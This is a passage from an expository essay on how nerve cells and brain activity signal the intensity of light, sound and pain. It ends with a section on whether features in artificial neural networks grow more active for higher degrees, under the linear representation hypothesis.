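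Edgar Adrian managed this by adding a valve amplifier to his recording instrument. In *The impulses produced by sensory nerve-endings*, Adrian and Zotterman (1926) cut away a frog's muscle until only one sense organ remained, then stretched the muscle and recorded the organ's response. Adrian's 1932 Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres*, reports that the impulses in a fibre from such an organ stay the same size as the stretch increases, but their rate rises from about 10 per second to 50 or more.

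The firing rate also depends on how quickly the muscle stretches, so it doesn't measure length alone. Some sense organs stop responding so soon that they have little time to signal anything by rate. Adrian thought these limits mattered little in the body, where a stimulus usually affects many sense organs. His example was the nerve that carries blood pressure signals from an artery in the neck. As the pressure rises, each fibre fires faster and more fibres become active.

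Vision was harder to study this way. Haldan Keffer Hartline found that a single light receptor in the horseshoe crab fires much like the frog's stretch receptor. But when Adrian recorded from the optic nerve of vertebrates, he learned little about how receptors respond to light, because other cells in the retina had already combined and altered the receptors' signals.

### A response that levels off

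Many cells in the visual system respond more strongly to contrast than to the overall amount of light. The contrast of a striped pattern is the difference between its highest and lowest luminance, divided by their sum. Stripes with luminances of 60 and 40 therefore have a contrast of 20%. As the contrast increases, a typical cell's firing rate rises steeply and then levels off. Physiologists often describe this with the Naka–Rushton equation,

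*R* = *R*max × *c*ⁿ ÷ (*c*ⁿ + *c*₅₀ⁿ),

where *c* is the contrast, *R*max is the highest rate the curve approaches, *n* sets its steepness, and *c*₅₀ is the half-saturation contrast, at which the response is half the maximum. The table uses *n* = 2 and compares a cell that reaches half its maximum at 20% contrast with one that does so at 60%.

| Contrast | Half-saturation at 20% | Half-saturation at 60% | Average of the two |
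|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

When the contrast doubles from 40% to 80%, the first cell's response rises by only 18%. That is too little to explain the ratings given by the people Rodríguez Arribas and colleagues tested. Their ratings grew linearly with contrast or levelled off slightly, so doubling the contrast should make a pattern seem nearly twice as strong. The average response of the two cells rises by 43%, and the average of a group with a wider range of half-saturation contrasts could match the ratings more closely.

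### Dividing by the neighbours

A cell's response might level off because the cell can't fire any faster. It could also level off because of divisive normalisation, in which the input that drives a cell is divided by the combined activity of a group of nearby cells. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1996) treat this kind of adjustment as gain control in *Linearity and Gain Control in V1 Simple Cells*. V1, or primary visual cortex, is the first area of the cortex to receive most of the signals from the eyes. Each V1 cell responds to a small part of the scene, called its receptive field, and many respond most strongly to stripes of a particular orientation.

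In a simple version of the model, the response is *D*² ÷ (σ² + *P*), where *D* is the drive from the pattern, σ is a constant and *P* is the activity of the neighbouring cells. Suppose that, for stripes in the preferred orientation, *D* equals the contrast *c* and *P* equals *c*². The formula becomes *c*² ÷ (σ² + *c*²), which is the Naka–Rushton equation with *n* = 2 and σ as the half-saturation contrast.

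The two explanations make different predictions when the stripes are tilted so that they drive the cell half as strongly. If only the cell's top firing rate limited its response, enough contrast would still bring the cell to that rate. Under normalisation, the tilted stripes produce a quarter of the response to the preferred orientation at every contrast, so the response levels off at a quarter of the maximum. The ratio between the responses of cells with different preferences therefore stays the same as the contrast changes. A population can signal orientation by this ratio and contrast by its overall activity.

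Normalisation also makes a cell's firing depend on patterns that don't drive the cell. With σ at 20%, vertical stripes of 20% contrast produce half the maximum response in a cell that prefers them. Adding horizontal stripes of 40% contrast leaves the cell's drive the same but increases *P* from 400 to 2,000, so the response falls to 400 ÷ 2,400, or 0.17 of the maximum.

Responses also change with recent experience, which physiologists call adaptation. Suppose a cell is exposed to strong patterns for some time and its half-saturation contrast moves from 20% to 60%. According to the table, its responses to 40% and 80% now differ by 0.33 of the maximum instead of 0.14, which makes strong patterns easier to tell apart. But 10% and 20% become harder to tell apart, and a half-maximal response now corresponds to a contrast of 60% instead of 20%.

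Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) adapt to luminance in several ways. In *Neurons in primary visual cortex represent distribution of luminance*, Wang and Wang (2016) changed how often bright and dark stimuli appeared. In 52% of cells, the responses most sensitive to changes in luminance shifted gradually with the distribution. Another 35% responded to unusual luminances, such as dark stimuli when most were bright. The other 13% signalled the mean luminance. Most of these cells were therefore better suited to detecting changes than to measuring the overall level of light.

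### Does visual cortex follow luminance or brightness?

Luminance is the amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength. Brightness is how bright the surface looks. The two differ in simultaneous contrast, an illusion in which a grey square looks brighter on a black background than an identical square does on a white one. A cell should respond equally to the two squares if its firing follows luminance, but more to the square on black if its firing rises with brightness.

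Rossi, Rittenhouse and Paradiso (1996), in *The Representation of Brightness in Primary Visual Cortex*, examined whether firing in V1 correlates with perceived brightness, which researchers had not expected. In the kind of stimulus that Rossi and Paradiso used, as described in *A Neurodynamical Model of Brightness Induction in V1*, the light over a cell's receptive field stays constant while the areas on either side slowly become lighter and darker. The constant area seems to brighten as its surroundings darken, and to dim as they lighten. Many cells' firing followed the same pattern, rising as the surroundings darkened and falling as they lightened.

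A cell that responded only to the luminance in its receptive field would have fired steadily. A cell that responded to any difference between the centre and its surroundings would have fired twice in each cycle, once when the surroundings were lighter and once when they were darker, because they varied around the centre's luminance. The timing of the recorded responses counts against both. But a cell that responds only when the centre is lighter than its surroundings would behave as observed, so the recordings can't show whether V1 already signals brightness or signals a difference that other areas use to work out brightness.

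Surfaces look much the same in different lighting. A white page in the shade can reflect less light than a grey card in the sun, but it still looks white. MacEvoy and Paradiso (2001), in *Lightness constancy in primary visual cortex*, found that light outside a V1 cell's receptive field alters its response, and they linked this to the constancy of perceived lightness.

Colour provides another test, because two colours of equal luminance can differ in brightness. *The Brightness of Colour* reports brain scans of three people who viewed coloured rings. V1 responded more to a saturated blue ring than to a yellow or paler blue ring of the same luminance. When the rings had the same brightness but quite different luminances, the responses were nearly identical. These results agree with the recordings from single cells, although three people are a small sample and scans measure the combined activity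 of many cells.

Other work suggests that V1 carries information about both luminance and contrast. Wang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *V1 neurons respond to luminance changes faster than contrast changes*, rapidly changed luminance and contrast together. Most cells carried information about luminance early in the response, and later all of them carried information about both. Averaging over the whole response could miss this change. *A Unified Account of Perceptual Layering and Surface Appearance* points out that people can distinguish light levels in a uniform field, which has no contrast, so some signal of overall luminance must also reach perception.

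The brightness signal may also be spread over two kinds of cell. ON cells respond when light increases, and OFF cells when it decreases. Mazade, Jin and colleagues, in *Cortical mechanisms of visual brightness*, found that large uniform surfaces produced similar increases in the two pathways in cats, and that the average of both responses rose with the brightness of the surface. An OFF cell recorded alone could easily seem unrelated to brightness. But a surface that sends more light to the eye usually has both a higher luminance and a higher brightness, so the rising average alone doesn't show which of the two the cells signal.

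V1 may also receive part of its brightness signal from earlier stages of the visual system. *The effects of distractors on brightness perception based on a spiking network* cites evidence that simultaneous contrast arises before the brain combines the signals from the two eyes. *Evaluating the Talbot-Plateau law* describes a long dispute about flickering light. If a light flickers fast enough, it looks as bright as a steady light of the same average luminance. Charles Sherrington found that this held for flicker in one eye but not when the brain had to combine flicker from both, and he concluded that the averaging happens in the retina. Other researchers have presented a separate image to each eye and argued from the results that the cortex produces some effects of the surroundings on brightness.

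### The dynamic range problem in hearing

For hearing, the main difficulty is that loudness keeps growing well above the sound level at which a sensitive nerve fibre reaches its maximum firing rate. Researchers call this the dynamic range problem. Most auditory neurons cover a range of only 20 to 40 decibels (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2009, *Dynamic Range Adaptation to Sound Level Statistics in the Auditory Nerve*), yet people can detect differences of about 1 decibel over much of the range of hearing (Willmore and King, 2022, *Adaptation in auditory processing*).

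Part of the answer is that fibres have different thresholds. The sensitive fibres, whose rates level off at low sound levels, fire the most in silence, more than 18 times a second. Fibres that fire less in silence start responding at higher levels and cover wider ranges, so some fibres should be able to signal a change at any level. But Willmore and King point out that this arrangement is wasteful, because in a loud environment most fibres use energy firing rapidly while their rates convey little about level.

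A louder tone also activates fibres that normally respond to other frequencies. A tone vibrates the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue in the inner ear, most strongly at a place that depends on the tone's frequency. As the tone gets louder, more of the membrane vibrates enough to excite the fibres there. Because of this spread of excitation, the number of active fibres can keep growing after those tuned to the tone have reached their maximum firing rate.

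Spread of excitation may also explain the near miss to Weber's law, in which people's relative sensitivity improves slightly as a tone gets louder. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* fits the Weber fraction with a power of intensity, whose exponent would be zero under Weber's law. The exponent is −0.09 for a tone and −0.03 for broadband noise, which already contains many frequencies and so leaves less room for excitation to spread. When another noise covers the neighbouring frequencies, the exponent is 0.04, so the improvement disappears. Zeng regards spread of excitation as the likely cause but notes that nobody has tested how accurately it predicts these exponents.

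The inner ear also compresses the range before the nerve fibres respond. Outer hair cells amplify faint vibrations much more than strong ones, so the membrane's movement grows more slowly than the sound. Heinz, Issa and Young (2005), in *Auditory-Nerve Rate Responses are Inconsistent with Common Hypotheses*, estimated this growth from nerve recordings in cats. Near threshold, each extra decibel of sound added about one decibel of movement, but at higher levels it added only 0.36. Measurements in chinchillas and people have given about 0.2. At these higher-level rates, a 60-decibel increase in sound adds 12 to 22 decibels of movement. The most sensitive fibres benefit least, because they use up much of their range near threshold, where there is little compression.

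### Adapting to the sounds around

Sound levels in a quiet street or a noisy bar usually stay within a limited range for a while, so a cell can signal them better by shifting the range of levels it responds to. Dean, Harper and McAlpine (2005), in *Neural population coding of sound level adapts to stimulus statistics*, found such shifts in the auditory midbrain of guinea pigs. The cells adjusted to the mean and variance of recent sound levels, and to more complex features of their distribution. As a result, the cells as a group became more accurate near the most common levels, as efficient coding predicts.

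*Meta-adaptation in the auditory midbrain under cortical influence* describes a later experiment that alternated between a quiet and a loud environment every five seconds. The noise changed level every 50 milliseconds. In the quiet environment, 80% of the levels lay between 45 and 57 decibels, and in the loud one, 80% lay between 69 and 81. Suppose a cell's firing rate climbs from 0 to 100 spikes per second between 35 and 65 decibels. Its rate then varies across the common quiet levels but stays at 100 for all the common loud ones. If the cell's range shifts to between 55 and 85 decibels, its rate climbs from 47 to 87 spikes per second across the common loud levels.

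After this shift, 83 spikes per second corresponds to 80 decibels instead of 60, so anything that uses this cell to judge the absolute sound level must account for the change. In guinea pigs, part of the adaptation takes about 160 milliseconds and another part takes tens of seconds. The cells also adapted faster after repeated exposure to the two environments, and cooling the cortex reduced this improvement, which suggests that the cortex partly controls the midbrain's adjustment.

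If every cell adapted completely, average firing would be the same in a loud place as in a quiet one. But Willmore and King note that cells shifted differently, and that their thresholds did not fall below a baseline in quiet surroundings. *Level-tuned neurons in primary auditory cortex adapt differently* proposes that cortical cells with a preferred level specialise in quiet sounds, because they stay sensitive to them even when the average level is high. Together, different kinds of cells could preserve information about absolute level that any one of them loses.

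The benefit of adaptation to perception is less certain than its effect on the cells. *Listening in complex acoustic scenes* reports that in monkeys, adaptation to the mean sound level did not appear to change how well midbrain cells or the animals detected tones in noise. Adaptation might still help in comparing levels, which is a different task from detecting a tone.

### Is loudness the total number of spikes?

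One simple theory is that loudness is proportional to the total number of spikes in the auditory nerve. This total increases both when fibres fire faster and when more of them become active, so it can keep growing after many fibres have reached their maximum firing rates. Computer models had usually supported the theory. *Is loudness simply proportional to the auditory nerve spike count?* (Relkin and Doucet, 1997) tested it with recordings from chinchillas.

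They recorded a combined electrical signal from the whole nerve instead of counting spikes fibre by fibre. Doucet and Relkin (1997) explain in a companion paper that the area under this signal is proportional to the number of spikes if all fibres contribute equally. On logarithmic scales, the count grew 33% less steeply than loudness for a 1,000 Hz tone and 66% less steeply for an 8,000 Hz tone. If loudness increased tenfold, the count would therefore increase about 4.7 times for the lower tone and 2.2 times for the higher one.

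The brain could correct for the slow growth of the spike count at one frequency by raising the count to a power. But to match loudness, that power would have to be 1.5 at 1,000 Hz and 2.9 at 8,000 Hz. No single correction would work for both tones, so Relkin and Doucet rejected the simple sum. Their loudness data came from people and their spike counts from chinchillas, but they thought this difference was unlikely to explain the result. The mismatch comes mostly from the uneven spread of excitation along the basilar membrane, which occurs in both species.

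Spike rates could still determine loudness in a more complicated way. The model in *Modeling the Influence of Bandwidth and Envelope on Categorical Loudness Scaling* compresses the rates of single fibres and adds them up in groups. It then expands each group's total, to represent processing in the brain, and adds the expanded totals to get loudness. If doubling a group's total more than doubles its contribution, loudness depends on how the spikes are distributed among groups as well as on their number. Two sounds could then produce the same number of spikes but differ in loudness.

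### When loudness grows too fast

Hearing loss provides a further test of whether loudness depends on the total firing of the nerve. In some people with inner ear damage, loudness grows unusually fast as a sound gets more intense, which is called loudness recruitment. Damage to outer hair cells is an obvious explanation, because it reduces compression and makes the membrane's movement grow more steeply. If loudness does depend on total firing, that firing should also grow more steeply.

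Heinz and colleagues tested this by exposing cats to intense noise for four hours and recording from their auditory nerves at least 30 days later. They compared eight cats with normal hearing, six with mild losses and four with moderate losses. As expected, the estimated movement of the membrane grew more steeply in the damaged ears. But the firing of individual fibres in response to tones did not, and neither did the total firing over roughly the first 30 decibels above threshold, where recruitment already occurs in people.

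They also tested whether the damage had narrowed the range of the fibres' thresholds, which would make more fibres start responding at once. The thresholds were more spread out in the damaged ears, with an average standard deviation of 10.2 decibels, compared with 6.7 in normal ones. Firing did not grow faster, probably because the noise had also damaged inner hair cells, which pass the vibration on to the nerve. That damage would have slowed the growth of firing and cancelled the effect of losing compression.

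The brain might compensate for a weaker signal from the ear by amplifying it. Heinz and colleagues simulated a simple version of this by rescaling the damaged ears' total firing to match normal firing at 95 decibels. The result resembled recruitment only for mild hearing losses, and only when they left out fibres tuned to high frequencies, so a single increase in gain did not explain recruitment in general.

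More recent experiments still point to changes in the brain. *Neural signatures of auditory hypersensitivity following acoustic trauma* describes people with normal thresholds whose auditory nerve was in worse condition on one side. A tone of the same level seemed louder in the ear with the poorer nerve, especially when the tone was faint. If fewer spikes always meant less loudness, it should have seemed quieter in that ear. The same paper reports that mice became more sensitive to small increases near threshold after noise damage. *Map plasticity following noise exposure in auditory cortex of rats* reports that faster growth of loudness in behavioural tests accompanied increased gain in the auditory cortex.

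The ear may still cause recruitment in some cases. *Measurements From Ears With Endolymphatic Hydrops and 2-Hydroxypropyl-Beta-Cyclodextrin* argues for a cochlear origin based on physiological measurements from ears with other kinds of damage. The cats in Heinz and colleagues' earlier study had roughly equal damage to inner and outer hair cells, whereas estimates for people usually attribute 70% to 90% of hearing loss to outer hair cells. Heinz and colleagues also did not know whether the cats experienced recruitment. Their result is strong evidence against a general rule that loudness equals total firing, but it doesn't show that every case of recruitment begins in the brain.

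### Why one cell is not enough

A group of nerve cells can carry enough information to detect small changes in intensity even if its total activity does not equal perceived intensity. In *Auditory Frequency and Intensity Discrimination Explained Using a Cortical Population Rate Code*, Micheyl, Schrater and Oxenham (2013) simulated a group of cells with properties like those of cells in the primate auditory cortex. The cells' firing rates could account for the smallest differences in intensity that people detect. This supports a rate code spread over many cells, but, as with Weber's law, how well people tell sounds apart does not determine how loud the sounds seem.

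A cell can fire at the same rate for different brightnesses when the surroundings differ, and for different sound levels when it has adapted. Other cells can resolve the ambiguity if they respond to the surroundings, adapt less or have different thresholds. Brightness and loudness are therefore more likely to depend on comparisons and weighted combinations across many cells than on how fast any one cell fires.

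## How does the nervous system signal the intensity of pain?

Instruments can measure luminance and sound pressure, but nothing outside the body corresponds to pain in the same way. How much a hot plate or a needle hurts depends on its temperature or force, the state of the skin, how the spinal cord and brain process the signal, and what the person is paying attention to. Researchers have therefore compared people's pain ratings with the signal at several stages between the skin and the cortex.

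### Nerve fibres in the skin

Nociceptors are sensory nerve cells that respond mainly to stimuli strong enough to injure. Some have C-fibres, which carry impulses at about 1 metre per second. Others have A-fibres, which have an insulating sheath and can carry them dozens of times faster.

In *Peripheral Neural Coding of Pain Sensation*, Meyer and Campbell (1981) used an infrared laser to heat the skin to between 41 and 49 °C for three seconds at a time. They compared the responses of 15 C-fibre nociceptors in anaesthetised monkeys with the pain ratings of 12 people, and the two curves matched closely. Because they divided each response by the response to a first stimulus of 45 °C, the match shows only that firing and pain grew in similar proportions, and a given firing rate need not always go with the same amount of pain. Another group of C-fibres, which respond to gentle warmth, matched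 the ratings poorly. A typical one already fired at 41 °C, and its response stopped rising once the temperature passed 47 °C.

The match between C-fibre nociceptors and pain broke down when the researchers burned the palm at 53 °C for 30 seconds.

| Stimulus to the palm | People's pain | C-fibre nociceptors | A-fibre nociceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief heat before the burn | Rises with temperature | Firing rises in similar proportion | Little firing |
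| The burn itself | Stays intense | Firing drops within 5 seconds | Firing rises for 5 seconds and stays high |
| Brief heat 10 minutes after the burn | Much stronger, with 49 °C rated four times as high as before | Firing weaker than before | Firing much stronger than before |

To check that A-fibres carried the extra pain, Meyer and Campbell used an inflated cuff to stop the blood flow to the arms of two people. Losing blood flow blocks A-fibres before C-fibres. After 40 minutes the burned skin was much less sensitive, but heat on nearby uninjured skin hurt as much as before. The sample was very small, and the result may not apply to the rest of the body. On hairy skin, a burn lowered the pain threshold but did not significantly change people's pain ratings above 46 °C, and many C-fibres there became more sensitive.

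Recording from people avoids having to compare species. Gybels, Handwerker and Van Hees (1979), in *A comparison between the discharges of human nociceptive nerve fibres*, recorded from eight C-fibres in people who also rated what they felt. Van Hees and Gybels (1981), in *C nociceptor activity in human nerve*, extended the recordings to more than a hundred fibres. When the skin was heated, a fibre's firing rate and the skin temperature predicted equally well whether the person would feel pain. But the average rate rarely exceeded 2 spikes per second even when the heat hurt badly, while pressure could drive the same kind of fibre above 10 spikes per second without causing pain. Pressure also excites touch fibres, so the effect of a nociceptor's firing may depend on the activity of other fibres at the time.

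The timing of impulses may matter as well. Koltzenburg and Handwerker (1994), in *Differential ability of human cutaneous nociceptors to signal mechanical pain*, shot a small metal cylinder at the back of people's hands, and faster impacts hurt more. When they repeated the impacts more frequently, the pain increased although the nociceptors produced fewer impulses, according to *Analysis of Nociceptive Information Encoded in the Temporal Discharge Patterns*. This may be because each impulse's effect in the spinal cord outlasts the impulse, so the effects of closely spaced impulses add up.

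Recent recordings suggest that fast A-fibres are important for mechanical pain. In *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors*, Bouchatta, Thorell and colleagues (2026) pressed a 1-millimetre tip into the skin with forces equal to the weight of about 2 to 100 grams. Firing rose with force in both myelinated A-fibres and unmyelinated C-fibres, but about five times as steeply in A-fibres. A separate group of 21 people found the stronger forces unpleasant more often. The force measurements come from only three fibres of each kind, and how often people call a stimulus unpleasant is a rough measure of how much it hurts.

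Firing rates in the skin may not fully explain how well people discriminate painful forces. *Human Foot Outperforms the Hand in Mechanical Pain Discrimination* combines people's judgements with a larger set of recordings, from 40 nociceptors. People discriminated painful forces better on the foot than on the hand, but firing did not rise significantly more steeply with force on the foot. For A-fibres, the estimated slopes were 13.3 on the foot and 10.2 on the hand, with wide margins of error, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The foot's advantage could also come from the number of fibres involved or from processing in the spinal cord and brain.

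### Cells in the spinal cord

Nociceptors pass their signals to cells in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter. *An electrophysiologist’s guide to dorsal horn excitability and pain* describes three main types. Low-threshold cells respond to light touch, nociceptive-specific cells respond only to harmful stimuli, and wide-dynamic-range cells respond to both touch and pinch.

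Dubner, Kenshalo and colleagues (1989), in *The correlation of monkey medullary dorsal horn neuronal activity*, found that some wide-dynamic-range cells followed pain intensity more closely than nociceptive-specific cells did. They studied an area of the brainstem that processes pain signals from the face. They trained monkeys to respond when a painfully warm device on the face became slightly hotter, and took faster responses as a sign of more intense pain. The monkeys were faster to detect an increase of 0.4 to 0.8 °C from 46 °C than from 45 °C. The wide-dynamic-range cells whose firing rose most steeply with temperature also responded more strongly to the increase from 46 °C. The other wide-dynamic-range cells and the nociceptive-specific cells did not.

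The firing of the same group of cells also matched the monkeys' detection speed when the order of the stimuli changed. The monkeys detected an extra degree faster, and the cells fired more strongly, when temperatures had been going up than when they had been going down. The added heat was identical in both comparisons, so the cells' firing followed the animals' behaviour more closely than it followed the size of the increase. The first comparison also conflicts with Weber's law, which predicts that a fixed increase is harder to notice from a higher starting level.

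*Responses of primate spinothalamic neurons*, however, found no systematic difference between the heat responses of wide-dynamic-range cells and those of cells that respond only to strong stimuli. The recorded cells send signals from the spinal cord to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Their peak firing rose as a power of skin temperature, with an exponent of 2.1 for stimuli lasting 30 seconds and 3.2 for those lasting two minutes. Firing rates can therefore differ at the same final temperature, depending on how long the heat lasts.

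Wide-dynamic-range cells also respond to touch, so a moderate firing rate could come from a vigorous rub or a mild pinch. *Noise or signal*, a review of activity in the dorsal horn, concludes that these cells code the intensity of a stimulus well but not its quality. Experiments in which Mayer and colleagues electrically stimulated the human spinal cord suggest that the cells' activity can nevertheless be enough to cause pain. Wide-dynamic-range cells may carry the magnitude while other cells help to identify the stimulus as painful.

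### Recruiting more cells

A stronger stimulus can also activate more cells. In a made-up example, a warm probe makes 20 spinal cells fire 10 spikes per second each, for a total of 200. A hotter probe makes 40 cells fire 15 spikes per second each, for a total of 600. The total triples because twice as many cells fire, each 50% faster.

A larger probe at the original temperature might make 60 cells fire 10 spikes per second, which also gives a total of 600. If pain depended only on the total, the large probe would hurt as much as the hot one. *Spatial summation of pain is associated with pain expectations* notes that pain does increase with the area stimulated, as recruitment predicts, but it doesn't accelerate as it typically does when a stimulus of fixed area gets stronger. Separate areas of heat also stop adding to each other's pain when they are more than about 10 centimetres apart. The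 nervous system therefore doesn't simply add up all nociceptive activity. One possible reason is that stimulating a larger area also activates more inhibitory cells.

Both kinds of change also occur in the brain. Kenshalo, Giesler and colleagues studied 73 cells in the thalamus of anaesthetised macaques and found that the cells responded more strongly to stronger painful stimuli (*Responses of neurons in primate ventral posterior lateral nucleus to noxious stimuli*). *Ensemble encoding of nociceptive stimulus intensity* reports recordings from four brain regions in rats. In every region, a stronger laser pulse raised both the average firing rate and the number of responding cells.

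Individual cells in the cortex track intensity less consistently. For *S1 Employs Feature-Dependent Differential Selectivity of Single Cells and Distributed Patterns*, researchers pinched the paws of mice with forces from under 2 grams to 300 grams and measured activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin. About 22% of the imaged cells responded more strongly as the force increased, 15% responded about equally to all the forces, and 61% had irregular patterns. But the share of cells that responded rose with force, so the number of active cells could indicate intensity even though most individual cells could not.

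### Control from the brain

The brain also sends signals down to the spinal cord that weaken or strengthen the signals coming up from the skin. This is called descending control, and it is one reason the same level of firing in the skin's nerves can produce different amounts of pain.

Researchers can study inhibition in the spinal cord through counterirritation, in which one pain relieves another elsewhere on the body. *Psychophysical and Electrophysiological Approaches to the Pain-Relieving Effects of Heterotopic Nociceptive Stimuli* tested the hypothesis that this relief begins in the spinal cord. The experimenters stimulated a nerve in the leg and recorded both the sensation and a reflex that passes through the cord, while applying painful stimuli to the opposite arm or the nose. Inhibition that acted only on the brain would reduce the sensation but not the reflex, so recording both helps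 to locate the inhibition.

Descending inhibition can also fail. *Selective deficiencies in descending inhibitory modulation in neuropathic rats* reports such failures after nerve injury, along with stronger responses and more spontaneous firing in wide-dynamic-range cells of the thalamus. A local anaesthetic applied to the spinal cord reduced the spontaneous firing, so at least some of it depended on signals from the spinal cord. In people, *Keeping pain out of mind* links the control of pain to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. It used brain scans of 14 men who felt pain from normally harmless heat after researchers irritated their skin with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot.

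### Graded activity across the brain

Brain scans measure changes in blood flow or oxygen that accompany the activity of many thousands of cells. In 1999 Coghill and colleagues reported that activity rises with pain intensity in many regions on both sides of the brain, including areas involved in sensation and movement. They argued that this spread could explain why people remain aware of how intense a pain is even after extensive damage to the cortex.

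Some brain regions may track the strength of the stimulus, while others track the intensity of the pain. *Dissociable Brain Activation Responses* used prolonged electrical pain and concluded that the primary somatosensory cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, seem to track the stimulus. The secondary somatosensory cortex seemed to track the pain.

Researchers can combine measurements from many small volumes of the brain instead of looking for one region. Wager and colleagues (2013) did this in *An fMRI based neurologic signature of physical pain*, which reports four studies with 114 participants in total. They used machine learning to assign each volume a weight so that the weighted sum of activity predicted pain caused by heat. The resulting signature is the kind of probe that researchers use on artificial networks.

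*Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* reports that the classifier distinguished pain from harmless warmth, from anticipating or remembering pain, and from images related to social rejection in 90% to 100% of individuals. Its response also tracked reported pain more closely than it tracked the heat, and an opioid painkiller substantially reduced that response. *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain* describes an earlier classifier that distinguished painful from painless heat with about 87% accuracy in cross-validation but 75% on a separate test set.

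Later studies found that the signature also predicts pain from pressure and electric shocks. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* notes that the signature does not respond to threat cues, unpleasant images or the sight of someone else in pain, and that it explains little of the variation in pain when the stimulus stays constant. Much of its success therefore comes from distinguishing stronger stimuli from weaker ones.

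Comparing pain between people is harder still. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* reports that, when people were exposed to heat of 47 and 48 °C, those who reported more pain did not show correspondingly more brain activity. The researchers also calculated each person's signature response, in case their first analysis was not sensitive enough, and still concluded that ratings and activity are dissociated. One person might use higher numbers than another for the same pain, or the scans might not detect a real difference in how much it hurts.

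Researchers have also tested the signature in newborn babies, who cannot rate their pain. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* found it in their brains, but did not find a second signature that reflects contributions to pain beyond the signal from the body. Without ratings, researchers cannot directly check whether the first signature measures the intensity of a baby's pain. Facial expressions are not an easy substitute for ratings, because the existing pain signatures failed to predict them in adults, according to *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*.

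### Pain or salience?

Brain activity that increases with pain might not be specific to pain. Coghill, Talbot and colleagues (1994), in *Distributed processing of pain and vibration by the human brain*, noted that many regions active during pain are also implicated in processing harmless sensations. Iannetti and Mouraux (2010) and Legrain and colleagues (2011) developed this into a more general challenge, which the philosopher Kim Soland summarises in *Pain Intensities*. They argued that the regions known as the "pain matrix" also respond to harmless stimuli, in the same places, and that these regions detect salience, or how much a stimulus stands out and attracts attention. A more painful burn is usually also more salient, because it contrasts more with what came before it.

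In *Selective nociceptor activation in volunteers by infrared diode laser*, the size of the brain's electrical response to laser pulses correlated closely with each person's pain ratings. Pulses too weak to hurt felt like a touch and produced smaller responses at similar times. Salience could explain these results, because the pulses that hurt more were also harder to ignore.

Defenders of pain-specific patterns reply that regions can overlap while the patterns within them differ. Suppose that painful heat produces activity of 3 and 1 in two small patches of a region, while a sudden noise produces 1 and 3. The total is 4 in both cases, so the region's average activity is the same for both. A signature that subtracts the second patch from the first gives 2 for the heat and −2 for the noise. The pain signature did not respond to threat cues or unpleasant images, which are useful tests because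 they attract attention without causing physical pain. Harmless warmth is a weaker test because it doesn't attract much attention.

These tests are good evidence against the signature being a general alarm, but weaker evidence about why its strength varies from one pain to the next. If greater attention doubled the responses to the heat from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2, the signature would rise from 2 to 4. It would still indicate pain, but the increase would reflect attention. Testing this requires experiments that vary how surprising or distracting a stimulus is while keeping reported pain constant.

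Attention can change the pain itself. Soland cites a paper by Buhle and Wager that lists many studies in which people felt less intense pain while doing a demanding task. Pain can also interfere with attention. Eccleston found that people with severe chronic pain did much worse on difficult tasks. If distraction reduces both pain and brain activity, it is difficult to tell whether the activity follows pain or attention.

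### How strong it feels and how much it bothers

Asking people to rate "pain intensity" is also ambiguous, because a pain has both a sensory intensity (how strong the sensation is) and an affective intensity (how unpleasant it is). The two usually rise together, with a correlation above 0.9, and the studies behind Wager and colleagues' signature did not separate them.

Soland cites an experiment by Valentini and colleagues in which hypnotic suggestion changed the unpleasantness of pain independently of its sensory intensity. Another experiment, described by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), used hypnotic suggestion to change the sensory intensity of painful heat, which altered activity in the primary somatosensory cortex. An earlier study by the same team had changed only the unpleasantness, and the effect appeared in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the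 inner surface of the brain that researchers often link to emotion. The team concluded that the two regions are relatively specialised, which allows for some overlap between them.

Wager and colleagues' signature includes both sensory regions and regions linked to unpleasantness. Suppose two people rate the sensory intensity of the same heat at 7 out of 10. One of them, after a suggestion that the heat will not bother them, rates its unpleasantness at 3, while the other rates it at 7. The two people should differ in a signal of unpleasantness but not in a signal of sensory intensity. Soland concludes that a theory of pain has to explain sensory intensity and unpleasantness separately.

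## Does a feature in an artificial network respond more strongly to a higher degree?

Physiologists can record only a small sample of the cells that respond to a sound or a burn. Researchers with access to an artificial network can read every number inside it, so they can check directly whether a feature is more active when a text describes a higher degree of something. A widely used hypothesis about how networks hold information implies that it will be more active. The experiments so far better support a weaker claim, that the order of the activations often matches the order of the degrees.

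### Intensity as scaling

The linear representation hypothesis is the view that activation vectors are weighted sums of feature directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the term's popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Chris Olah, who worked on that paper, wrote a follow-up note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) because he thought the paper's definition had conflated two claims. One is that every feature lies along a single line. The other, which Olah considers much more important, is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

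He says linear features have two properties. "Composition as addition" means the vectors of different features add up. "Intensity as scaling" means a more intense instance of a feature multiplies the same vector by a larger number. Suppose a mild ache contributes the vector (1, 2). A pain three times as intense should contribute (3, 6). If the text also mentions a hospital, which contributes (4, −2), the totals are (5, 0) and (7, 4). The hospital vector is at right angles to the pain vector, so a probe along the pain direction still gives 2.2 for the ache and 6.7 for the stronger pain.

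This rules out some otherwise sensible codes. A network can't use unrelated directions for mild and severe pain, because scaling one can't produce the other. It can't use preferred values either, because the activation vector would then change direction as the degree rises instead of only getting longer.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a less obvious exception, which it calls value-coding. Its example is a feature whose activation equals the cosine of an angle. Doubling the activation from 0.4 to 0.8 gives the cosine of a different angle, not a stronger version of the same cosine. Doubling it again gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle.

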